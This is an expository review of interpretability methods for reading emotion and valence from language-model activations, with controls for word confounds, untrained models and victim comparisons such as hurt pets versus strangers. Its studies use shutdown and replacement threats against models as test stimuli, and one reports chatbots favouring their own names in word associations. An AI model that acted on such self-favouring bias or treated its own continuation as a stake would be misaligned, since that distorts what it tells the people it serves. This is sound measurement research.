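Another approach is to convey emotion through the situation, without emotion words. Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes of this kind for *Whether, Not Which*. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The scenes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation, and each scene has a neutral counterpart.

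Keeman trained linear classifiers to separate the emotional scenes from the neutral ones, using activations from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in base and post-trained versions. The AUC was at least 0.999 in all six models and reached its ceiling within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with almost 1 for texts that contained emotion words.

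The emotional scenes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so the classifiers might have detected vividness rather than emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 more texts that were rich in detail but contained no emotion, about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. In the post-trained Llama 3.2 1B, the classifier gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional.

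This makes vividness an unlikely explanation in that model, but the contrast between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier had been trained on all the scenes used to calculate the 0.999, but on none of the 24 detailed texts. The detailed texts also left out human stakes and relationships, so a classifier that detected people in difficult situations, or perhaps just people dealing with one another, would have produced much the same result. A stricter control would use equally vivid texts about the same people in which nothing goes wrong or especially well.

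The eight emotions include ecstasy and admiration as well as grief and rage. The near-perfect AUC therefore shows that the models distinguish emotional scenes from unemotional ones, a distinction closer to arousal than to valence. The classifiers for the eight emotions are more relevant to valence because they had to separate grief from ecstasy.

Keeman also tested whether emotion or topic organises the activations. If emotion does, activations for grief over a death should be closer to those for grief over a ruined career than to those for rage in a related situation. None of the 48 tests was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But there were only four scenes for each combination of emotion and situation, so the tests had roughly a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, and they don't settle the question. No independent panel of readers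 checked whether the scenes evoke the intended emotions.

In a follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) expanded the collection to 192 matched pairs. In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother co-signed the original account, and the balance has grown by 4%. Both versions have the same people, papers and phone.

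Removing emotion words did not remove every verbal clue. VADER, a program that scores text from a list of positive and negative words, still found a highly significant difference between the emotional and neutral versions. The strongly valenced words it recognised included "death", "died" and "wrong", though none named an emotion. Its scores would be a poor guide to valence, since the median was slightly positive for grief (+0.06) and clearly negative for amazement (−0.45). So a simple word list can't explain how a model could recognise grief in these scenes. But a model's word associations are much richer than VADER's, and "urn" probably has a very negative baseline even though it names no emotion.

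### High scores from a model that has learned almost nothing

A classifier or direction can separate two groups of texts very well before the model has learned anything about the concept. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction. At the earliest published checkpoints, including one near random initialisation, this direction separates new prompts from the same collections with an AUC of about 0.9 or more, even though the model can't yet predict ordinary English.

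Random vectors are enough for this. In thousands of dimensions, the random starting vectors $e_w$ of different words $w$ are nearly at right angles to one another, so if each has length 1, the dot product of two different words is about 0. As a simplification, suppose the activation for a text is the average of its word vectors, $h = \sum_w q(w)\,e_w$, where $q(w)$ is the share of the text made up of word $w$. The direction from harmless to harmful texts is then

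$$v = \sum_w \big(p_{\text{harmful}}(w) - p_{\text{harmless}}(w)\big)\,e_w$$

where $p$ is the word's average share in each group, and the dot product with a new text is

$$h \cdot v \approx \sum_w q(w)\,\big(p_{\text{harmful}}(w) - p_{\text{harmless}}(w)\big)$$

This is a word-count classifier. If "steal" makes up 2% of the words in harmful prompts and never appears in harmless ones, one "steal" in a ten-word prompt adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the result. If "recipe" makes up 3% of the words in harmless prompts and never appears in harmful ones, one "recipe" in the same prompt subtracts 0.003. The model only supplies a separate label for each word.

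When a language model rewrites the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, the AUC at early checkpoints falls to between about 0.6 and 0.8. It then rises unevenly during training and is high again in the finished models. The finished models' directions therefore respond to more than the original words. The AUC on the original prompts didn't show this change because it was near its ceiling throughout training. The reworded prompts keep much of the original sentence structure, which may explain why the early AUC doesn't fall all the way to 0.5.

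*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports the opposite edit, which replaces the harmful content of a prompt with something harmless but keeps its form. In one set of results, classifiers correctly labelled 99% to 100% of the original malicious prompts but only 18% to 37% of the harmless rewrites. They labelled most of the rewrites malicious, apparently because of trigger words and the phrasing of the instructions.

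A direct safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on untrained copies of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this for BERT on film reviews and counts only the trained model's advantage over randomly reinitialised versions. It also uses a similar control for estimating where places are in the world, one of the more dependable results for linear methods. When a small Pythia model kept its trained word embeddings but had random layers above them, a linear formula still explained about 38% of the variance in location at the last layer. A valence result for pets needs the same comparison because the words in sad and happy posts about dogs differ at least as much as place names do.

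### Same outcome, different announcement

A valence direction should also give similar readings for the same outcome, regardless of how the model learned about it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. Their models moved through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half the runs, a message announced the destination a few steps in advance. The researchers computed a direction from the difference in means between good and bad outcomes.

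The direction still mostly worked when the wording changed. When fitted on runs that reported the result as a signed number and applied to runs that reported it in a sentence, it kept at least 87% of its AUC's margin above chance in every model. But when fitted on announced runs and applied to unannounced ones, it kept only 24% to 55% of that margin, even though both kinds of run ended with the same numeric report of the score.

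They also edited transcripts from one model, Qwen3-4B. Swapping the good and bad announcements reversed the average difference in readings between good and bad outcomes one turn after the landing. Swapping the reports of where the wind had carried the model changed the difference by only 18%. The landing report gave just a coordinate in this experiment, so the announcement stated the outcome more clearly, and an edited transcript could contradict itself later. Still, a reading taken after an event can depend heavily on a sentence from before it.

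Li and colleagues point out that this would make sense if valence itself depends on expectations. A person who has dreaded a diagnosis for a week may well feel differently from someone who hears it unexpectedly. But it complicates any comparison of stories about pets. A story in which a dog dies after a long illness usually gives many warnings, while a story about a hit-and-run gives none, so their valence readings could differ even if the model represents the deaths as equally bad.

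### The same controls for a hurt dog

Each control has a version for pets, and each leaves something open.

| Control | Pet version | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite outcomes | The vet saved, lost or weighed our dog | "Saved" and "lost" have their own valence |
| Changed number | Our 30-kilo dog ate 5 or 500 grams of dark chocolate | People who mention a dog and that much chocolate are usually writing about poisoning |
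| No emotion words | The lead hangs by the door, and the water bowl has been dry for a week, or is full | A dry bowl may have the tone of the pet-loss stories it appears in |
| Reworded test texts | "The vet put our dog down" becomes "the old retriever had his last injection" | The new text is still about the death of a pet |
| Untrained model | The same sentences in a randomly initialised copy | The copy has no topic baselines from training, so it reveals only differences in the words of the test |
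| Changed announcement | The vet expects the dog to live or to die, and it lives | A difference may be a real effect of expectation |

The chocolate example has an advantage over the others because a large amount of dark chocolate is far more dangerous for a dog than for a man. The reading should therefore rise more steeply with the amount when the dog eats it. If it does, the model has combined the amount with information about dogs. A steeper rise would not show that the model treats dogs as a special kind of victim, because the dog really is in more danger.

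Combining controls helps more than using one alone. A researcher could write scenes without emotion words, change the outcome with a single number, and test the direction on reworded versions. If the reading still followed the outcome, it would be hard to explain by individual words or by the general tone of writing about dogs. It could still reflect the tone of writing about dogs in danger, since owners write about every bad outcome in the table. Testing harms that people rarely describe, such as cold tea poured over a dog, would address this better. A scene could vary only the temperature of the tea, from lukewarm to scalding, although the hottest version would again resemble familiar reports of cruelty.

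## Comparing victims: how to isolate the effect of who is harmed

To test whether a model treats dogs as a special kind of victim, researchers have to change the victim and keep the event the same. Swapping "dog" for "man" does this, but it also changes the topic. A crossed design reduces this problem by pairing every victim with every event, including events in which nobody is harmed.

### Subtracting each victim's starting point

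Suppose a model gives these invented average readings:

| Victim | Neutral event | Harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Stranger | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

The raw gap between the harmed pet and the harmed stranger is −1.4 − (−0.8) = −0.6. But the pet's reading was already 0.3 lower when nothing bad had happened. Harm lowers the pet's reading by 1.2 and the stranger's by 0.9, so only −0.3 of the gap is specific to harm. This result is called a difference in differences:

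$$D = (r_{\text{pet, harm}} - r_{\text{pet, neutral}}) - (r_{\text{stranger, harm}} - r_{\text{stranger, neutral}})$$

Economists estimate the effect of a policy the same way, by comparing the change in a region that adopted it with the change in one that did not.

The method assumes that, without any special effect of pets, harm would lower both readings by the same amount. This assumption fails if readings flatten out at the negative end, because a reading that starts lower can then fall less. $D$ is also noisier than the raw gap. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 0.1, the raw gap has a standard error of 0.14 and $D$ has one of 0.2. The raw gap of −0.6 would then be more than four standard errors from zero, but the $D$ of −0.3 would be only one and a half. Using the same events for both victims should reduce the noise.

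The neutral event also has to be equally ordinary for both victims. "Someone fed the dog" describes a routine event, but "someone fed the man" suggests that he is ill or a prisoner. "Photographed" is a better verb because it is ordinary for both.

Tests of models' attitudes to animals have the same difficulty. *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (2024) used each prompt with six animals (dog, cat, rabbit, horse, cow and chicken). In one prompt, John steals his neighbour's animal, which is plausible for all six. Another asks for help designing a meat farm, which is an ordinary request for chickens but shocking for dogs.

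*Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked models to continue statements about killing, processing or eating animals. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models continued in a neutral or approving way 59.4% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. This comparison changes the event as well as the victim, because killing a pig for food is legal and routine in most countries and killing a dog for food is not. Both tests also measure what models write, and a refusal may reflect post-training more than any internal representation of valence.

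### Why neutral pet sentences are not enough

The bookkeeping used so far gives each victim one baseline and one identity effect, whatever the event. Both would cancel in a difference in differences. To describe what $D$ can detect, the terms have to depend on the combination of victim $v$ and event $e$:

$$r_{v,e} \approx b_v + e_e + i_{v,e} + n_{v,e}$$

Here $b_v$ is the general baseline for the victim, $e_e$ is the effect of the event, and $i_{v,e}$ is the identity effect for this victim in this event. The last term, $n_{v,e}$, is the extra baseline from text about the particular combination, such as hurt pets. If $i$ and $n$ are both zero for neutral events, then

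$$D \approx (i_{\text{pet, harm}} - i_{\text{stranger, harm}}) + (n_{\text{pet, harm}} - n_{\text{stranger, harm}})$$

Subtracting the reading for a sentence about photographing a dog removes the general tone of writing about pets. It doesn't remove the tone of writing about hurt pets, because the photography sentence doesn't carry that tone. The −0.3 could come entirely from the identity effect or entirely from sad and angry stories about hurt pets.

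Researchers could add a third kind of sentence that mentions hurt pets without describing a new injury. For example, they could compare "The charity for injured dogs moved to a new office" with the same sentence about a charity for injured men. If the reading for the dog charity were 0.25 lower than for the men's charity, tone could account for most of the −0.3. However, a model that represents injured dogs as victims might also respond to the charity's dogs, and subtracting the difference between the charity sentences would then remove part of the identity effect.

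### Threats to a model, its user or a coworker

Most published comparisons of victims involve people or the model itself. In a 2026 study, for example, researchers redirected a threat from a model to its user and then to a third party. They used a method called the Jacobian lens to translate the model's activations into words, then counted how many of the top words were on a list of distress words. The count was highest when the threat was to the model and lowest when it was to the third party. In the main experiment, a threat to the model had about 15 times as much effect as a user's bad mood.

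This comparison of targets is a raw gap, like the −0.6 in the example, because it doesn't subtract the score for a harmless message about each target. The threats in the main experiment were to retire or replace the model if it failed at its task. Science fiction often shows machines facing replacement, while text about replacing an employee may be dry business news.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, came closer to a difference in differences. Ferrara used the pain direction from Tagliabue and colleagues, who had reported that it responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. The experiment quoted 20 insults and threats in three settings: addressed to the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, and said to the user by their partner. Ferrara averaged the projections onto the pain direction in each setting, then subtracted the average for 20 neutral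 requests in the same setting to cancel the effect of the setting's own words.

The table gives the resulting increases, in standard deviations of the neutral requests. Ferrara first took readings at the late layer. The creators of the pain direction had used the middle layer for their own comparison.

| Model | Late layer: assistant | Late layer: coworker | Late layer: user | Middle layer: assistant | Middle layer: coworker |
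|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 6.16 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 | 5.85 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.61 | 3.60 |

In the late layer, harm to the assistant had the smallest effect in every model. In the middle layer, it had a clearly larger effect than harm to the coworker only in Qwen2.5 7B. Harm to the assistant had reliably the largest effect in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 15 of 64 in the larger one. A researcher who read only one layer could therefore have concluded that harm to the assistant has the largest effect or the smallest, depending on the layer.

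The settings also differ in more than the victim. The coworker hasn't heard the insult yet, and the user plans to say it, so a late layer might respond to the need to talk the user out of it. The increases are also hard to compare because Ferrara divided each one by the standard deviation of the neutral requests in its own setting. If two insults each raise the projection by 6, but those standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the increases become 6 and 4.

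Ferrara made a similar comparison using first-person and third-person sentences about pain, each measured against control sentences in the same person. In Llama, first-person pain raised the projection by 6.0 and third-person pain by 2.9. The ratio was also about two to one in both Qwen models. If a model responded only to the topic of pain, the first-person and third-person increases should have been similar.

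The direction was computed from first-person sentences, which probably explains some of this difference but not all of it. Its cosine similarity with a third-person version was 0.73 in Llama, so even if both kinds of pain moved the activations equally far, the third-person movement would project only about 73% as far onto the first-person direction. The observed figure is lower, at 48%.

### The same dog with a different owner

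Changing "my dog" to "her dog" keeps the species and its general baseline the same, so the word "dog" can't explain a change in the reading. This swap also directly tests whether the victim's relationship to the speaker matters, since that relationship is part of what makes an animal a pet.

But possessives have typical contexts too. "Someone hurt my dog" probably appears mostly in posts by distraught owners, while "someone hurt her dog" could easily come from a novel or a local news report. The owner of a hurt dog is also a victim, so changing the possessive changes who suffers. If the owner is the user, a reading at the reply position may reflect sympathy for the user more than anything about the dog.

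Sentences about damaged belongings can show how much of the effect comes from "my" in general. Suppose the reading for "my dog" (−1.9) is 0.4 lower than the reading for "her dog" (−1.5). If "someone damaged my bike" reads 0.2 lower than "someone damaged her bike", then half of the gap between the dog readings is not specific to animals.

Varying an animal's owner can show whether being a pet matters within a single species, but not whether a pet differs from a human stranger. Rabbits are useful for this comparison because people keep them as pets, test drugs on them and eat them. "The family's rabbit" and "the laboratory's rabbit" keep the species the same, though the two phrases are still associated with different kinds of text.

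No published study seems to have tried this with valence readings for harmed pets. The nearest research concerns people's tendency to feel more for members of their own group (the in-group) than for outsiders (the out-group). In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) tested whether language models reproduce this tendency. They told a model to take the role of, for example, a person from Japan, and gave it a short account of something that happened to a person from Brazil. The model then rated how intensely the person from Brazil had felt a given emotion. They combined each of 6,050 real accounts with every pairing of identities, covering 21 nationalities, five religions and 18 names for racial or ethnic groups.

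This design removes each identity's general baseline. If a model gives higher ratings whenever the person in the account is Brazilian, it does so for Brazilian and foreign readers alike. With one name per nationality or religion, every identity has equal weight in the in-group and out-group averages, so such tendencies cancel exactly. The design doesn't remove baselines for particular pairs of identities. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its lowest average rating when the reader was from Palestine and the person in the account was from Israel. Hou and colleagues attribute such results to historical conflicts, which are described in the model's training text. The design would also fail to remove the suspected baseline for hurt pets, because that baseline belongs to the combination of pets and harm.

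With the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rated compatriots' emotions 2.40 standard deviations higher than foreigners', or about 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Stricter instructions to stay in character raised the gap to as much as 3.78 standard deviations, or about 74 points. This looks more like role-play of a partisan person than a fixed difference in how the model represents victims. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B had smaller gaps. Llama 3.1 70B had almost none, averaging 0.13 standard deviations across all conditions, and its gap was sometimes reversed for religion. The ratings measure how strong an emotion is, regardless of whether it is pleasant, so they are closer to arousal than to valence.

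Later work moved from ratings to the model's internal connections. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for 165 identities and swapped "we" with "they" while keeping the identity fixed, much like changing "my dog" to "her dog". The four base models tested continued the "we" prompts more positively, with average sentiment scores of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for "they".

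Prama and colleagues then identified the 300 connections that contributed most to positive continuations for "we" and the 300 that contributed most to negative ones for "they". The two sets shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama 3 8B. In the larger model, positive continuations for "we" and negative ones for "they" therefore depend on partly separate connections. A gap between "my dog" and "her dog" could likewise combine two effects with different causes.

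Models don't simply copy this bias from users. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) analysed real chatbot conversations and found no significant in-group warmth or out-group hostility in the users' messages. Both measures were about twice as high in the models' replies.

### Regression on the training text

Another approach is to measure the training text and estimate how much of each reading it predicts. For a set of sentences about many different harmed victims, a researcher could fit

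$$r_j = \beta_0 + \beta_f \log f_j + \beta_s s_j + \gamma P_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $r_j$ is the reading for sentence $j$, $f_j$ is how often the victim and the harm occur together in the corpus, and $s_j$ is the average emotional intensity of those passages. $P_j$ is 1 if the victim is a pet and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the formula fails to predict. The coefficient $\gamma$ is then the estimated effect of being a pet at equal frequency and intensity.

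Researchers should count how often the victim and the harm appear together. For the facts studied in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the quality of a linear representation correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). The number of passages about hurt dogs would probably also be a better predictor than the number of mentions of "dog".

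*The Pile* (2021), which documents a widely used training corpus, averages the sentiment of words that occur in the same sentence as "he" or "she". It finds no significant difference overall, but an average can hide large differences in what people write. "Military" and "criminal" occurred more with "he", while "little" and "happy" occurred more with "she".

*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) counted individual emotions instead and found that joy occurred mostly with words for men. But one of its smaller corpora contained no mention of non-binary people together with any emotion. For rare victims, such as pet axolotls, there may be too little text to estimate the intensity.

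The training text of many models isn't public. To relate bias to how often professions occurred in the training data, *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) had to estimate those frequencies from word counts for books from 1700 to 2000. Such an estimate would be especially poor for pets, because old books contain no posts from pet-loss forums.

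A more basic problem is collinearity, which means that the predictors vary together. If nearly all victims with intensely emotional text are pets, the regression has little basis for deciding whether intensity or being a pet lowers the reading. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\gamma) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\text{Var}(P)\,(1 - R^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unexplained part, $n$ is the number of sentences, and $R^2$ is how well frequency and intensity together predict whether the victim is a pet. If $R^2$ is 0.9, the standard error is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as it would be without the overlap. Adding sentences about more dogs and more strangers shrinks the error but leaves the overlap in place. The researcher needs exceptions, such as pets that people write about calmly (stick insects, perhaps) and victims who aren't pets but attract intense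 writing, such as infants or elephants killed by poachers. These exceptions may be unusual in other ways as well.

Poor measurement of intensity can make the victim's identity seem to affect a reading when it doesn't. For example, if each extra point of intensity lowers a reading by 0.5, text about hurt pets is 1.2 points more intense than text about hurt strangers, and nothing else affects the reading, then the true gap is −0.6 and is due entirely to intensity. If noise in the intensity scores halves the estimated slope to −0.25, the regression attributes −0.25 × 1.2 = −0.3 to intensity and wrongly attributes the remaining −0.3 to the victim being a pet.

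The study of names in tweets shows the value and the difficulty of such a regression. Van Loon and colleagues found that controlling for the frequency of Black names removed most of the link between embeddings and implicit racial bias, while controlling for the share of Black residents only about halved it, to 0.12. The share of Black residents explains more than half of the variation in name frequency. If both controls were in the same regression, this overlap alone would make the standard error of each at least 1.4 times as large. The researchers could separate the explanations fairly well because they had data on many metropolitan areas and could count the names directly. Nobody seems to have run a comparable regression on valence readings for harmed animals.

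### Animals that exist only in the prompt

A researcher can avoid the influence of training text about a particular animal by inventing one. One prompt might explain that a velm is a small animal that lives with a family, sleeps in their kitchen and has a name. Another would describe the velm as a small animal that lives in river mud and avoids people. Both would end with "Someone hurt the velm", so any difference in the readings must come from the description. Comparing each reading with one from a control ending, such as "Someone photographed the velm", would remove the description's general effect.

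The invented word isn't entirely neutral. The model may split "velm" into pieces that resemble "velvet" or "helm", so the researcher should use many invented names and pair each with both descriptions. The model's representation of a new word might also change too little with context, as happened with rare names in older models, so finding no difference could just mean that the model hasn't applied the description to the word.

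A more serious weakness is that the description brings pets to mind. A model that reads about a small animal asleep in a family's kitchen may represent the velm as something very like a cat, and carry over the usual tone of stories about hurt cats. The test therefore may not remove the concept's baseline, even though it removes the word's. Descriptions that avoid typical pet scenes would make this less likely. For example, the velm could be a slow, cold animal that lives in a flooded cellar, where someone visits it every day and would be sorry to lose it. If the model still represents harm to this velm as worse than harm to one that nobody visits, familiar stories about pets are a less plausible explanation.

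No published valence study seems to have used invented pets, but there is evidence that identity given only in a prompt can change a model's associations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, researchers asked several chatbots to match words with the names of models, companies and chief executives. The chatbots matched positive words such as "peace" and "love" with names associated with themselves, and negative words such as "war" and "hate" with a competitor's. The preference disappeared when the researchers used a programming interface where nothing identified the model to itself, and returned when they added a line of text identifying it.

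The names and the training text were the same in both cases, so a company's general reputation can't explain the change. This is strong evidence that a stated identity can have an effect beyond a word's baseline. But the identity was the model's own, and the test recorded its answers, not its activations. A model that has been told its name may also reproduce a well-known pattern in text, where people speak well of their employer.

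Prama and colleagues used the placeholder "abc" in place of an identity, which allows a similar check for groups. Comparing "we" with "they" for a group called "abc" would show how much of the difference comes from the pronouns alone.

### Which speaker, and which visitor?

A clean comparison of victims may still miss an effect if the direction represents someone else's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for separate representations of different speakers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, choosing each speaker's emotion independently. For example, an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

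The vector for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two vectors for the emotion of whoever wasn't speaking also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker and the other speaker were nearly at right angles. So the model seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, without reserving a special set of vectors for the assistant. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

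The emotion vectors from the stories, which the team used in most of its experiments, are closer to the vectors for the present speaker. That speaker is the assistant at the reply position, so if a user writes that someone hurt their dog, the reading on the "sad" vector there may reflect the tone of the coming reply and largely miss the user's grief. The vectors for the other speaker could capture more of that grief, but they also seem to include how the present speaker might react to it. Neither set of speaker vectors was made to represent the dog's suffering, because the dog isn't a speaker.

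Berg and Kaiser studied whose state the valence reflects in a variant of their two-zone experiment. They rewrote the transcripts so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visited the zones. Because they supplied the valence through steering, stories about Maya or the zones could not explain the result.

Steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice of zone about as much as steering during its own visits. The ratio between the two effects was 1.08 in OLMo-2 32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5 32B and 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio varied with the wording of the question, but no model showed a consistently larger effect from steering during its own visits.

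A second experiment put both visitors in the same conversation, and the visitor did matter somewhat. The model's own choice responded more to steering during its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice responded more to steering during hers. However, in OLMo-2, random directions also had more effect during the chooser's own visits, so some of this may be a general tendency to give those visits more weight. The model also predicted the choice of Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering affected this prediction at least as much as it affected the model's own choice.

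Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the zone, which anyone can take into account. Similarly, in a story about someone hurting a dog in a park, a negative reading may attach to the park or the whole scene without showing that the dog was the one who suffered. But visiting a zone is very different from being injured, and the experiment measured choices, so it doesn't rule out that a victim's identity affects the readings.

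### Is the emotional text a confound or the cause?

A serious objection to all these controls is that they treat emotional text about hurt pets as a confound, when a language model has nowhere else to learn that pets matter to people. If it represents pets as special victims, it probably learned to do so from text in which people wrote about them with unusual feeling. A regression that controls for the intensity of that text might then remove the effect it was supposed to measure.

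Intensity may be a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Writers regard pets as special, so they write about hurt pets with more feeling, and the model learns to represent pets as special. If the whole effect runs through intensity, $\gamma$ will be zero when intensity is held equal, even though the model has the representation the researcher was looking for.

There is good evidence that the kind of text models train on reflects how writers respond to other people's identity. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour in a conflict. Commenters expressed more warmth and understanding towards posters of their own gender. A model that learned to predict these comments would have to learn something about the genders of the commenter and the poster.

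Research on in-groups also suggests that models get their bias from the text they are trained on. Savcisens's (2025) commentary on that research, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, says that models probably pick up "us versus them" thinking from biased training data. Neuroscience News' *AI Mirrors Human Bias* reports that filtering polarising content out of the fine-tuning text reduced this bias. Tracing the bias to text gives no reason to think the models were never really biased.

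The case for controlling is that a model could give a hurt dog a very negative reading for either of two reasons. It may have learned only that sentences about hurt dogs tend to come with grief and outrage, or it may have learned something more general about animals that people live with, which it applies to each new case. Both can be learned from emotional text, but only the second would justify saying that the model represents pets as a special kind of victim. Without a control, a researcher would mistake the first for the second.

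Controlling for frequency can also be clearly right, as it was for the names in tweets. Black names were rare in some areas because few Black people lived there. Frequency therefore affected the score independently of anyone's attitude, and removing its effect lost nothing of interest. Controlling for the amount of text about hurt pets is less clearly right, since people may write more about pets because they care about them. But where frequency only makes a vector better trained or changes its geometry, it is still a nuisance.

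The objection therefore counts against treating a $\gamma$ near zero in the regression as proof that the model has no identity effect. It is much weaker against tests with new cases. There is no emotional text about a velm in a flooded cellar to control for, and a model that learned about pets from emotional text can still use everything it learned. If the model represents harm to the loved velm as worse than harm to the ignored one, it doesn't matter that it first learned the difference from stories about dogs.

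A researcher who runs the regression should report the pet coefficient both with and without a control for intensity. If the coefficient is −0.6 when controlling only for frequency and −0.1 when also controlling for intensity, then pets get more negative readings at equal frequency, but most of that difference is associated with the emotional intensity of the text.

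## Does the response follow the words, the speaking role or the named character?

Messages that attack the model get higher readings on Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction than messages in which users describe their own suffering. The victim's identity is only one possible reason, as with the hurt dog and the hurt man. The two kinds of message also use different words, and an attack on the model targets whoever speaks next. The third version of the paper, dated 31 October 2026, tests these explanations with a series of controls, several of which would also work for comparisons involving pets.

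### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

The researchers wrote 420 short conversations, 20 in each of 21 categories. Eleven categories contain harm to the model, such as insults, shutdown threats, repeated rejection of its work and gaslighting (trying to make someone doubt their own memory or judgement). In five more, the user suffers physical pain, bereavement, abuse, a psychological crisis or the shock of seeing someone harmed. The last five are ordinary: casual chat, factual questions, help with tasks, philosophical musings and creative requests.

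They ran these conversations through 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them base models and 14 post-trained. They took readings at the reply position, averaged the results for their two pain directions, and converted them to z-scores within each model. The table shows averages over the models.

| Direction | Harm to the model | User suffering | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
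| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

On the pain direction, harm to the model scored higher than user suffering in all 25 models, and higher than ordinary conversation in 23. User suffering scored highest on the other three directions, though only by 0.06 for negative emotion. So the models' activations do contain the information that the user's situation is bad. A grieving user, for example, scored −0.51 on pain but +1.02 on the most responsive negative control direction. If grief over a pet scores like other grief, two researchers could get opposite signs for the same message about a dead dog because one measured pain and the other negative emotion.

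In *'Disconcerting': Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026), a Fortune article published nine days before the third version, Berg said that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain". The averages support a weaker claim. Zero is the average of this mostly unpleasant pool, so the negative value for user suffering means little until it is compared with the value for ordinary conversation.

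It scored 0.25 lower, which the paper describes as falling below baseline. But a single category accounts for nearly all of this. Users in physical pain scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories. The average for the other four kinds of suffering is

$$\frac{5 \times (-0.60) - (-1.43)}{4} \approx -0.39$$

which is almost the same as for ordinary conversation. For most kinds of user suffering, then, the pain direction doesn't respond much either way.

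The main weakness of the comparison, which Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge, is that the content changes along with the victim, so the event and victim terms described earlier change together. The model faces hostility and pressure, while the user faces bereavement, crisis, abuse and illness. Gaslighting had the highest pain reading (+0.85), followed by repeated rejection (+0.72). Those messages might score highly no matter who received them.

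### What an average of word vectors can explain

The first control tests whether the words alone could produce the gap. The researchers applied their method for finding the pain direction to four sets of static word embeddings, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. They then scored the 420 conversations the same way.

These directions separated new pain sentences from controls with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. A method that ignores word order can therefore achieve much of the separation. The gap between harm to the model and user suffering has to be considered separately. The last column below excludes users in physical pain and is calculated from the published averages.

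| Source of the direction | Harm to the model | User suffering | Ordinary conversation | Gap | Gap without physical pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 language models | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 | +1.03 | +0.82 |
| GloVe, 100 dimensions | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.23 | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | +0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| word2vec | +0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| fastText | +0.04 | +0.48 | −0.58 | −0.44 | −0.63 |

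When physical pain is excluded, user suffering scores higher in three of the four embeddings. This makes the contrast with the language models even clearer than in the paper's own comparison.

The embeddings score harm to the model 0.32 to 0.62 above ordinary conversation, compared with 0.78 for the language models. Hostile vocabulary could explain a good part of why an insult scores higher than a question about a recipe. Unlike the language models, all four embeddings also score user suffering above ordinary conversation, because grief and abuse involve words associated with pain.

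The embeddings also differ from the language models in other ways. The two pain directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in the embeddings. Gaslighting ranks first in the language models and between 4th and 10th in the embeddings. Philosophical musings rank first in two of the embeddings.

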